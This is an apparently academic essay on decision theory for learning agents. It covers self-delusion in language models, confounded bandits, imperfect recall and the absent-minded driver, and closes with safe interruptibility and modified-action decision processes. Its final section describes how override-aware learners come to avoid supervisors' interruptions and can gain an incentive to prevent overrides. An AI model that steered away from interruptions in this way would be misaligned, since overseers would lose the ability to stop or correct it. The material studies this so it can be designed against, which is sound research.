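In a conversation, a language model's actions are the words it produces and its percepts are the words the user types. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that is asked what is on the menu and guesses cheeseburgers. The user corrects it to tacos, and it agrees, but it says cheeseburgers again the next time the user asks. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu, so a model that conditions on having written that sentence treats its own guess as if it came from someone who had seen the menu. If developers later add such conversations to the training data, training will reinforce the guess.

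The paper proposes a training method called counterfactual teaching:

1. The model predicts the expert's next action and samples its own action from that prediction.
2. The expert, who knows the hidden state, reveals what they would have done, and the trainer scores the model's prediction against it.
3. The trainer discards the expert's action, and the interaction continues from the model's action.

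The model then learns what an expert would do after actions that carry no information about the task. This requires an expert who can respond during training, because when the model's action differs from the recorded one, a recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a different task. The paper argues that more recordings would not solve this, and that training from recordings alone requires hypotheses about what the experts knew.

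The same error can arise when a user asks a model to act as if it had already achieved a goal. Suppose a bet wins 10 if a hidden coin shows heads and loses 20 if it shows tails, while not betting pays 0. Only people who bet end up with 10, so a model that conditions on ending up with 10 will bet, although the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. Conditioning on the goal makes the model treat the coin as showing heads, even though the coin is hidden.

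Little direct evidence shows how far current language-model agents delude themselves in this way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied such agents in a simple grid world and found that editing the text of an agent's reasoning strongly changed which actions it preferred, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive the agent would be had much less effect. Earlier text can therefore influence later actions, as self-delusion requires. But this doesn't show that the agents treat their own text as evidence about the world, since reasoning text also stores useful intermediate results. A direct test would compare how a model responds to the same unsupported guess when it appears in an informed user's words and when it appears in the model's own. A model that doesn't delude itself should change its beliefs about the guessed fact only in the first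 case.

### A casino that exploits inclinations

The model's guess about the boxes carried no information because the prize did not influence it. An agent's inclinations can be informative when their causes also affect the payoff, even if the agent can't identify those causes. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The confounders are hidden common causes of the choice and the payoff.

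In their example, a casino has two slot machines, which we can call A and B. Two facts determine which machine a gambler is drawn to: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The gamblers are unaware of this, but the casino has worked it out and built machines that detect drunkenness and adjust their payouts. The four cases are equally likely:

| Gambler | Lights | Drawn to | Chance of winning on A | Chance of winning on B |
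|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | A | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | B | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | B | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | A | 20% | 40% |

The chance of winning on machine A depends on who plays it:

- Gamblers who choose A for themselves win (10% + 20%) / 2 = 15% of the time.
- Gamblers sent to A at random win (10% + 50% + 40% + 20%) / 4 = 30% of the time.
- Gamblers who were about to play B but play A instead win (50% + 40%) / 2 = 45% of the time.

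The figures for machine B are the same. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, and inspectors who assign gamblers to machines at random measure a rate of 30%, although ordinary customers win only 15% of the time. Standard learning algorithms also find that the machines pay equally well, so they never do better than 30%. But a gambler who always plays the machine she was *not* about to play wins 45% of the time.

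Let i be the action the agent was about to take and a the action it takes instead. The value of doing a, given that the agent was about to do i, is

V(a | i) = Σₛ P(s | i) × E[u | s, do(a)]

The agent conditions on its intention, which is evidence about the hidden state, and then sets its action, which provides no further evidence. Replacing P(s | i) with P(s) gives the ordinary causal value, which is 30% here. Stern's proposal for doubtful interventions also conditions on an intention, but in that proposal the agent is choosing the intention, whereas here it already has the intention and is choosing whether to act on it.

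This value uses only information available at the time of the choice. A gambler who has just lost on A and wonders whether she would have won on B is asking a different question, because the loss is further evidence about the hidden state. Schulte and Poupart show that such hindsight questions require a causal model even when the agent learns from its own experience.

### Estimating these values

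With two machines, one can work out the missing value from the two that observers and inspectors already have. Half the gamblers sent to A at random were drawn to A anyway and win 15% of the time, so

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × V(A | B)

which gives V(A | B) = 0.45. With three machines, the corresponding equation for A has two unknowns, one for gamblers drawn to B and one for those drawn to C, and can't be solved without further assumptions.

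The alternative is to stop people just before they act, record what they were about to do, and then assign them an action at random. The experimenter averages the results separately for each intention. Park and Lee (2026), in *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, note that researchers long believed such values were impossible to sample, because nobody can take one action and also observe what would have followed from another. The experiment avoids this problem by intervening before the person acts. The casino's inspectors could have found the 45% figure by asking each gambler which machine they had been about to play.

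The experiment needs more data than an ordinary one because an agent with ten actions has a hundred values to estimate instead of ten. In the casino example, the extra data is worth collecting. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. A standard algorithm that kept separate estimates for each intention learned to act against the gambler's inclinations, while the same algorithm without separate estimates kept falling further behind.

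### When the intention adds nothing

The most an agent can gain by taking its intention into account is

Σᵢ P(i) × maxₐ V(a | i) − maxₐ E[u | do(a)]

In the casino, the gain is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 wins per play. It can't be negative if the values are accurate, because the agent can ignore its intention. It is zero when nothing hidden influences both the intention and the outcome, since P(s | i) then equals P(s).

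The gain can also be zero when the intention is strong evidence. In the one-step toxoplasmosis problem, suppose an agent notices that it is about to pet the kitten. Its chance of being infected rises from 50% to 80%:

| Intention | Value of petting | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 1 − 8 = −7 | −8 |
| Abstain | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2 |

Information about the hidden state helps the agent only if it changes which action is best. Here, petting is better by 1 in both rows, and its average value is −4, the same as the agent would expect without consulting its intention. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, an intention to take one box suggests that the opaque box is full, but taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more.

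Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, notes that consulting the intention cannot help if the causal graph implies that the intention is independent of the reward once the agent has set its action. If the graph allows them to be dependent, consulting the intention may help but isn't guaranteed to.

Schulte and Poupart's argument suggests that a computer program will often gain nothing from considering its own intentions. A program computes its intention from its inputs and perhaps some random numbers, so if it still has those inputs, the intention contains no further evidence about the world. The gamblers gain from considering theirs because they can't identify what is influencing them.

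A program may gain more from somebody else's intentions. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) describe a hospital that wants to automate a physician's treatment decisions. The physician can see a patient's mood and economic circumstances, but privacy rules prevent the program from using this information. In their simulation, the physician does worse than choosing treatments at random, and a program that ignores the physician does no better than random. A program that takes the physician's intended treatment into account before deciding does better than either. So the hospital shouldn't discard the physician's intentions merely because following them gives poor results.

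### Intentions over many steps

In a longer problem, an action also affects what the agent will later observe and intend. Let o be the situation the agent observes at a given step. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee define the value of taking a when the agent was about to take i, assuming it makes the best use of its later intentions:

Q(o, i, a) = r(o, i, a) + γ × Σ P(o′, i′ | o, i, do(a)) × max_b Q(o′, i′, b)

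Here r is the expected immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the next situation o′ and the next intention i′. The formula treats the intention as part of what the agent observes, so ordinary planning methods can solve it.

Their example is a shop where a program sees the stock level and whether the manager intends to reorder, and then makes the decision. Whatever the stock level, the expected reward is 0.9 if the program does the opposite of what the manager intends and 0.1 if it does the same. With a discount factor of 0.9:

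Always act against the intention: 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

Follow it once, then always act against it: 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2

Always follow the intention: 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1

The second figure is the value of following the intention now under the formula above. The introduction's table of optimal values gives 1 instead, which is correct only if the program keeps following the manager forever. This mistake is easy to make because both figures are values of following the present intention and differ only in what the program is assumed to do afterwards.

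The formula also assumes that the hidden influences are drawn anew at each step. Zhang and Bareinboim show that if a hidden cause also affects the situation the agent observes, the current situation and intention may not be enough. Earlier intentions can then provide further evidence, so the agent has to keep a record of them.

### Intentions that change once the agent overrides them

These values assume that acting against an intention doesn't change what later intentions indicate. A gambler who learns to play the machine she doesn't intend to play may start to anticipate the rule. She feels drawn to A, remembers the rule, and now intends to play B. If she reverses this intention too, she plays A and her chance of winning falls back to 15%. If she loses track of how often she has changed her mind, so that either machine is equally likely to be her original inclination, her chance of winning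 is 30% and her intention no longer helps her choose.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee reply that people often change their minds while deliberating, and only the final intention before the action counts. An experimenter then knows which intention to record, but that intention may not indicate the same thing once the gambler has learned the rule for overriding her intentions. To guarantee that it does, the process that forms her intentions has to stay the same. In a mechanised causal graph, this means there must be no arrow from the rule to the mechanism that produces her intentions.

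This condition is easiest to meet when the intentions come from a separate program that doesn't learn from the overrides. Otherwise, one can test it by following the intention in a few randomly chosen rounds. If gamblers who follow their stated intentions start winning more than 15% of the time, those intentions no longer carry the same information.

Skalnes describes another complication in sequences, using a car whose computer senses what the driver is about to do and can do something else. Suppose the computer changes the turn signal before the driver turns the wheel. The driver's intention for the wheel is then partly a response to the changed signal, so it may not indicate what the same intention would on an ordinary drive. Skalnes therefore estimates the chances of later intentions separately for each earlier override. The Q formula also allows for this, because its probability for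 the next intention depends on the action the agent actually took.

Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, raise a practical version of the objection. Doctors who know that an algorithm will make the decision have little reason to think carefully when reporting what they would have done. Their reports may become even less reliable after the algorithm has repeatedly contradicted them.

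Laurendeau and colleagues propose following the human's decisions until it becomes better to switch, and then no longer asking for new intentions. At the switch, the algorithm may take the human's current intention into account while acting against it. After that, it relies on measured facts and the intentions it has already recorded. The best rule of this kind does at least as well as either always following the human or never considering intentions. Choosing the switching point still requires data on what the humans intended. The paper discusses a back pain trial that randomly assigned treatments to 630 patients in two stages but did not record what the physicians would have recommended, so it considers combining the trial with data from ordinary practice.

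In the casino, a gambler using this method would act against her inclination on the first play and ignore her inclinations from then on. Over ten plays she would expect 0.45 + 9 × 0.30 = 3.15 wins, compared with 1.5 if she always followed her inclinations and 3 if she ignored them from the start. Acting against every inclination would bring 4.5 wins if her inclinations kept the same relation to the payouts. But if she began to anticipate the rule after the first play and reversed her choice twice each time, she would end up with her original choice and expect only 0.45 + 9 × 0.15 = 1.8 wins.

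## Checking a policy one action at a time

An agent with accurate values for its actions still has to find a good policy. Comparing whole policies soon becomes impractical, since two possible actions in each of 20 situations give 2²⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. Testing changes to one action at a time takes much less work, because each policy has only 20 such changes. A policy that no such change improves is optimal if the agent remembers enough, but it can be very poor if the agent forgets.

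### Policy improvement

In a Markov decision process, the agent observes a situation o that contains everything relevant to what happens next. Its action a brings an expected reward r(o, a) and leads to situation o′ with probability P(o′ | o, a), however the agent got to o. With a discount factor γ below 1, the value of taking a once and then following π is

V(o, a; π) = r(o, a) + γ × Σ P(o′ | o, a) × V(o′; π)

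The policy improvement theorem compares π with any other policy π′. Suppose that in every situation o,

V(o, π′(o); π) ≥ V(o; π)

so that taking one action from π′ and then returning to π never does worse than π. The theorem is that switching to π′ permanently never does worse either: V(o; π′) ≥ V(o; π) in every situation. The proof has three steps.

1. By assumption, V(o; π) is no more than the value of following π′ for one step and π afterwards.
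2. The assumption also holds in the next situation. Following π′ for a second step before returning to π therefore can't lower the value.
3. After n steps of this kind, the part of the value that still depends on π carries the factor γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. What remains is V(o; π′).

The same steps with the inequalities reversed show that if no change to a single action improves π in any situation, no other policy does better than π from any situation.

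The test has to include situations the agent never reaches. In the earlier two-step example, the safe option gives a reward of 1 and the plan gives 10 if the agent completes it. An agent might have a policy of choosing the safe option, and of abandoning the plan if it has somehow begun. Under this policy, beginning the plan is worth 0, so an agent that tested only the situations it reached would stay with the safe option. But at the second step, completing the plan is worth 10 and abandoning it is worth 0. Once the agent corrects this second action, beginning the plan is also worth 10, and changing the first action gives the best policy.

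The proof also requires rewards and probabilities that don't change with the policy, so it doesn't cover problems like Parfit's hitchhiker, where the world responds to the policy itself.

### Single changes in games

The one-deviation principle is a matching result in game theory. It applies to finite games in which every player sees all earlier moves. If no player can gain at any point by changing one action, no player can gain from any point onwards by changing a whole policy.

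To see why, suppose a player could gain by changing several actions. After the last change the player follows the original policy, so that change can be checked as a single change. If it gains nothing, the player can drop it without loss, and the change before it becomes the last. If every change gained nothing when its turn came, the player could drop them all and return to the original policy without loss, which contradicts the assumed gain. At least one of the changes must therefore improve the outcome on its own.

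An *information set* is a group of histories that a player can't tell apart, so the player's policy must be the same for all of them. A player with *perfect recall* remembers every information set it has been in and every action it took. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) calls the result for a single agent the "no single improvement" property. It holds under perfect recall if the agent's beliefs at each information set are consistent with its policy.

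### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A program can also learn a policy by considering changes to one action at a time. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced a method in which a program plays a game against itself many times. In each round, it calculates how much better each action at each information set would have been than following its current policy.

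Let I be an information set and h a history in it. The probability of h is a product of the player's own part and a part w(h) that comes from chance and the other players. The method sets the player's own part to one, as if the player had done everything it could to reach I. The counterfactual value of I is then

V_cf(I; π) = Σ w(h) × V(h; π) / Σ w(h), with both sums over the histories in I

where V(h; π) is the player's expected utility if everyone follows their current policies from h onwards. Let V_cf(I, a; π) be the same value when the player always chooses a at I. The regret for not choosing a is the average, over all rounds so far, of

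Σ w(h) × [V_cf(I, a; π) − V_cf(I; π)]

For an invented poker example, suppose the opponent has a strong hand 25% of the time and a weak hand 75% of the time. After a bet, the opponent raises with every strong hand and a third of the weak ones, so w is 0.25 for each kind of hand. Calling the raise loses 4 against a strong hand and wins 6 against a weak one, while folding loses 1:

Value of calling: (0.25 × (−4) + 0.25 × 6) / 0.5 = 1

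Value of folding: −1

If the current policy calls half the time, its value is 0. The round's regret is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding. These regrets are the same whether the player bets every round or once in a thousand. If the method also multiplied by the player's own probability of betting, a player that never bet would never learn how to answer a raise. It might then keep avoiding bets because it would answer raises badly, much like the agent that never begins the two-step plan.

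In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, a rule called regret matching. For example, regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. If no regret is positive, the player chooses at random.

The player's *overall* regret is the average amount per round that it would have gained by using the best fixed policy throughout. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that

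overall regret ≤ Σ (largest regret at I, or zero if that is negative), summing over the player's information sets

The player can therefore reduce its overall regret by working on each information set separately. With regret matching, the overall regret after T rounds is at most Δ × N × √A / √T, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest utility, N is the number of information sets and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. Playing four times as many rounds halves this bound. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' overall regrets are below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from its average policy.

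The program played two billion rounds of a simplified two-player Texas hold'em with about 1.6 trillion states in less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 0.0022 small bets per hand from the resulting policy, compared with 0.75 from a player who always folds.

This technical sense of counterfactual value is a special case of the general one. The calculation sets the player's earlier actions to those that lead to I, then sets the action at I. Later actions follow the current policy, and the other players' policies stay fixed. In Pearl's terminology, this is an intervention, not a counterfactual. Hammond and colleagues explain that a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense starts from an observation of what happened and then changes something. This calculation changes the earlier actions first and then conditions on having reached I.

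Zinkevich and colleagues assume perfect recall, so all histories in I contain the same earlier actions by the player. The player's own part therefore has the same value for each history and cancels out of the ratio, which makes it harmless to set that part to one. If the player forgets, two histories in I may require different earlier actions, and then no single course of action leads to both.

### The absent-minded driver

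Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a driver planning his trip home from a bar late at night. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he sees one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. His policy is therefore a single number p, the probability of continuing at any exit, and its value is

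V(p) = p × (1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when the slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Without randomizing, he could get only 1 by always continuing or 0 by always exiting. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomizing can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent may face the same information set twice on one path, a condition they call absentmindedness.

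Now suppose the driver is following this plan and sees an exit. In three trips he sees the first exit three times and the second exit twice on average, so he should give a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. If he changes only his present decision and would still continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his options are worth

Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

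He is indifferent, so no single change improves the plan.

Suppose instead that he reconsiders what to do at both exits. If α is his probability of being at the first exit, a policy of continuing with probability p now appears to be worth

α × (4p − 3p²) + (1 − α) × (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = (7α − 3) / (6α). With α = 3/5, this gives p = 1/3 and a value of 9/5, compared with 8/5 for the original plan. The driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he sees an exit, although he knew he would see one. But judged from the bar, continuing with probability 1/3 is worth only 1.

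The calculation is wrong because it changes the policy but keeps a belief that depends on the old one. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit on a third of his trips, so he should assign probability 3/4, not 3/5, to being at the first. With that belief, the formula gives p = 1/2, which changes the belief again. Repeating the correction leads to p = 4/9, where the belief and the policy are consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent policy, but its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

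Letting the belief vary with p from the start doesn't solve the problem either. A commenter on Wei Dai's blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* calculated that the value at an exit is then (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The numerator is twice V(p), because every trip with a nonzero payoff passes through both exits, so its payoff is counted twice. The denominator is the average number of exits the driver sees per trip. The formula therefore gives the average payoff per exit seen, which makes continuing look worse than it is.

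A mechanised graph helps separate these calculations. According to *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), a forgetful agent has a separate decision rule for each decision, while an absent-minded agent has one rule with arrows to several decisions. The two can look identical in an ordinary causal graph. An action intervention sets one of the driver's decisions and leaves the shared rule unchanged. A policy intervention sets the rule, which changes both decisions and how often he reaches the second exit.

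### The dispute over the driver

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between the principle of sticking to a plan unless one's information or tastes change and the principle of maximising expected utility given one's beliefs. They think the conflict is sharpest when the driver can't randomize. He then plans always to continue, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2.

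They discuss treating the driver at each exit as a separate self who takes the other self's behaviour as given. This produces the calculation with 8/5 on both sides, and they prove that the best plan always passes this test. But they don't consider this approach the only reasonable way to model the driver.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply that there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit. He can coordinate the two decisions only while planning. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion by a somewhat different analysis.

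*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) also explains how an agent's probabilities can change without new information. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, which the passenger can't tell apart. A $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the chance is 1/3, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average. These results are consistent because a passenger who buys at every exit holds two winning tickets whenever the car passes both, and so gains $5 per trip on average. The same double counting explains why the driver's plan is worth 4/3 at the bar and 8/5 at an exit, so the difference gives him no reason to change the plan.

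Piccione and Rubinstein answer in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that it is just as mysterious to assume that if the driver changes his mind now, this has no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances later. They imagine that a program makes his decisions, and that at an exit he can permanently replace it with one that continues with a different probability. If he believes he kept the original program at any earlier exit, replacing it can raise his expected utility. For example, switching to a program that continues with probability 1/3 raises it from 8/5 to 9/5.

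In this case the driver does control his later decision, so Aumann and colleagues' point about control doesn't resolve it. But he gains only if he kept the program earlier. If his policy is to replace the program whenever he can, he will replace it at the first exit on every trip, and this policy is worth only 1.

Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it. That calculation doesn't need a probability of being at the first exit. It also works when the driver can't randomize. In that case no policy passes Aumann and colleagues' test, because a driver who always continues would gain by exiting once, and one who always exits would gain by continuing once. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to the best plan is the right rule. The dispute is about how to justify following that plan once the driver is on the road. A modeller who only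 needs to rank policies can compute V(p) from the start without settling it.

### Poor policies that survive every single change

In the driver's problem, only the best plan passes the single-change test, but in other problems, poor policies can pass too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent chooses left or right twice but forgets its first choice before making the second. The reward is 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times, and 0 for a mismatch.

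Suppose the agent's policy is to choose left both times, which gives a payoff of 1. Changing either choice alone reduces the payoff to 0, but changing both to right raises it to 2. The policy passes a check that changes one action at a time, and it would still pass however large the payoff for choosing right both times.

An agent with perfect recall would not have this difficulty. It could first plan to choose right *if it had chosen right before*, which improves what it would do in a situation it never reaches. Changing its first choice to right would then yield 2. The forgetful agent can't make the first change, because its second choice has to be the same whatever it did earlier.

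When an agent is absentminded, checking one action at a time can miss an improvement even if the agent has only one rule. In another of the paper's examples, a driver passes up to three identical exits and gets 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. Always exiting is worth 0. Continuing just once doesn't help, since he would still leave at the second exit. But continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit is worth 6 × (2/3)² × 1/3 = 8/9.

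| Policy | Value | Best possible value | Does changing one decision help? | Does changing one rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits, continue with probability 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | No | No |
| Two exits, always continue | 1 | 4/3 | Yes | Yes |
| Three exits, always exit | 0 | 8/9 | No | Yes |
| Left both times | 1 | 2 | No | No |

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains how the single-change test relates to the slope of a policy's expected utility, which is a polynomial in the policy's action probabilities. The value of choosing an action once at an information set, multiplied by the average number of visits to that set, equals the polynomial's slope with respect to that action's probability. For the two-exit driver, this slope is 8/5 × 5/3 = 8/3 for both exiting and continuing, so shifting a little probability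 from one to the other has no first-order effect on expected utility.

They prove that a policy passes the test exactly when it meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. The best policy always meets them, but a poor policy can too. With two exits, the expected payoff 4p − 3p² has a single peak, and only the policy at that peak passes. With three exits, the expected payoff 6p²(1 − p) is also flat at p = 0, so always exiting passes even though its payoff is zero.

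A policy that passes this test is guaranteed to be best if the utility function is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The two-exit driver's function is concave, so the test works for him. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) shows that checking for concavity is computationally hard in games with imperfect recall.

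### How hard it is to find the best policy

For a single agent with perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. If the agent may forget, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, and allowing a small fixed margin of error doesn't change this. No polynomial-time algorithm can then solve every case unless P = NP.

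Finding a policy that passes the single-change test is easier. Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that this takes polynomial time at moderate precision. At very high precision, the problem is complete for CLS, a class that includes many searches for a local optimum, and no known fast algorithm solves every problem in that class.

With several players, there may be no equilibrium. The 2024 paper describes a penalty shooter who picks a side before the whistle, forgets her choice, and picks again when kicking. The shot succeeds only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will cover it. If she randomizes evenly each time, her choices often differ, and she would do better to pick the same side both times. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and researchers believe that class is harder than NP.

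A designer might prefer to give the agent a better memory. The two-exit driver would get 4 instead of 4/3 if he could remember passing an exit. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) shows that the gain from perfect recall has no upper limit in general. But it can be hard to work out whether the gain is large enough to justify adding memory. According to *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), deciding whether the gain reaches a given threshold is NP-hard.

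Some forgetting is unavoidable, however. Game theorists treat a team whose members can't communicate as one player who forgets, because each member acts without knowing what the others know. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) presents algorithms for solving such games. Their running time grows exponentially with a measure of how much private information the team must track. Under standard assumptions, no method can avoid this exponential growth in general, but the measure is small in many games, including some forms of team poker.

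In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems, including some with AI agents that can't tell whether they are in a test or in real use, and others with systems that must delete private data. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only on tiny problems. Regret matching, the rule from the poker program, was often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods, and the policies it found were at least as good. But the theorem that local regrets limit overall regret doesn't apply without perfect recall. Regret matching and the gradient methods search for policies that pass the single-change test, so in the left-right problem they could stop at left-left.

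## Computing values when others can override later actions

The calculations so far assume that an agent takes the action it chooses. But a supervisor may press a stop button, a safety filter may replace a dangerous command, or a damaged motor may fail to respond. The agent's later behaviour depends on these overrides as well as its policy, so a modeller has to decide whether the value of an action should take them into account. An agent that takes them into account predicts outcomes better, but it may also have an incentive to prevent them.

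### Interruptions that change what an agent learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its rewards will stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

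Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the world. Let I(h) be the chance that the situation calls for an interruption after history h, θ a limit on how often interruptions take effect, and π_INT the policy that the agent follows during one. The agent then acts with probabilities

P(a | h) = θ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h)

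This makes any policy interruptible, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, notes that it may also change what the agents learn. An agent is *safely* interruptible if the policy π it learns despite the interruptions eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without them. The limit θ has to start below 1, since an agent that is always interrupted in the same place can't explore beyond it, but θ can rise towards 1 as the agent learns.

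The best policy *given* the interruptions can fail this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, an agent can earn 0.9 and stay where it is, or earn 1 and move to a second place. It can earn 1 there too, but an interruption there would force it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5:

Always earn 1, without interruptions: 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

Always try to earn 1, with interruptions at least half the time: at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.75

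Stay in the first place: 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8

An agent that accounts for interruptions when it computes the values of its actions stays in the first location, where nobody interrupts it. It therefore avoids interruptions even though it has no button to disable.

Whether an agent learns this depends on how it estimates the value of its next situation. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, learn a table of action values from experience. Q-learning assumes that the best action will come next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. They also proved that Sarsa is not, but becomes so if its estimate uses a next action drawn from π. They left open whether a similar change would work for policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly.

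### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis from interruptions to overrides of any kind. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary Markov decision process with one extra function, P_A(a | π, o). This is the probability that the agent executes action a in situation o when its policy is π. There are now two policies:

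- The chosen policy π, which they call the virtual policy, gives the probabilities with which the agent selects its actions.
- The executed policy, which they call the empirical policy, gives the probabilities P_A(a | π, o) with which the actions occur.

Suppose the chosen policy goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and stops with probability 0.2. If a constraint forbids going left and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, the executed policy goes right with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.4.

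The function P_A takes the whole policy as input, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other situations before letting it proceed. The outcome then depends on those hypothetical actions as well as the action the agent selects, as it does with the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

Kenton and colleagues later redrew the causal graph with separate variables for the agent's decision D and the executed action X. An arrow runs from D to X, and only X affects what happens next. The mechanism variable of X describes how overrides work, and an arrow from it to the agent's decision rule means the agent adapts to overrides. A reader could mistake a similar arrow in the 2021 diagram for a sign that the agent sees the override before deciding.

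The new graph also separates two action interventions. Suppose that driving forward is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and that a supervisor turns 80% of "forward" commands into stops. Then

E[U | do(X = forward)] = 10

E[U | do(D = forward)] = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

The first is the value of driving forward, and the second is the value of deciding to.

### Four objectives

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several ways of defining the best policy agree. Langlois and Everitt showed that they come apart when overrides are possible. The first objective is to choose the policy with the highest total reward when the actions come from the executed policy:

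Total reward: maximise E[r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + … | do(π)]

The other three define a value Q(o, a) for executing a in situation o, and require the policy to select the action with the highest value. They differ in what they assume about the next action b:

Best next action: Q(o, a) = r(o, a) + γ × Σ P(o′ | o, a) × max_b Q(o′, b)

Next action from the chosen policy: Q(o, a) = r(o, a) + γ × Σ P(o′ | o, a) × Σ_b π(b | o′) × Q(o′, b)

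Next action from the executed policy: Q(o, a) = r(o, a) + γ × Σ P(o′ | o, a) × Σ_b P_A(b | π, o′) × Q(o′, b)

| Objective | Algorithm | Counts overrides of the present action | Counts overrides of later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Next action from the chosen policy | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Next action from the executed policy | Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |

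P_A does not appear in the formulas for the second and third objectives, so overrides do not affect them. Their solutions are the best policies for the same world without overrides. For the third objective, this follows from the policy improvement theorem.

In the fourth objective, Q(o, a) is the true value of executing a once and then continuing under the overrides. But the agent selects a as if a were then certain to be executed, so it uses the value of do(X = a) where it needs the value of do(D = a).

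A one-step problem isolates this error because it has no later actions to override. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, an agent chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override favoured whichever options the agent's policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always selected the best option, so the override nearly always executed one of the other two, and their average reward was −0.46. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those that earn more, learned to select the worst option with a probability of 65% and the best with a probability of 2%, for an average reward of 0.55.

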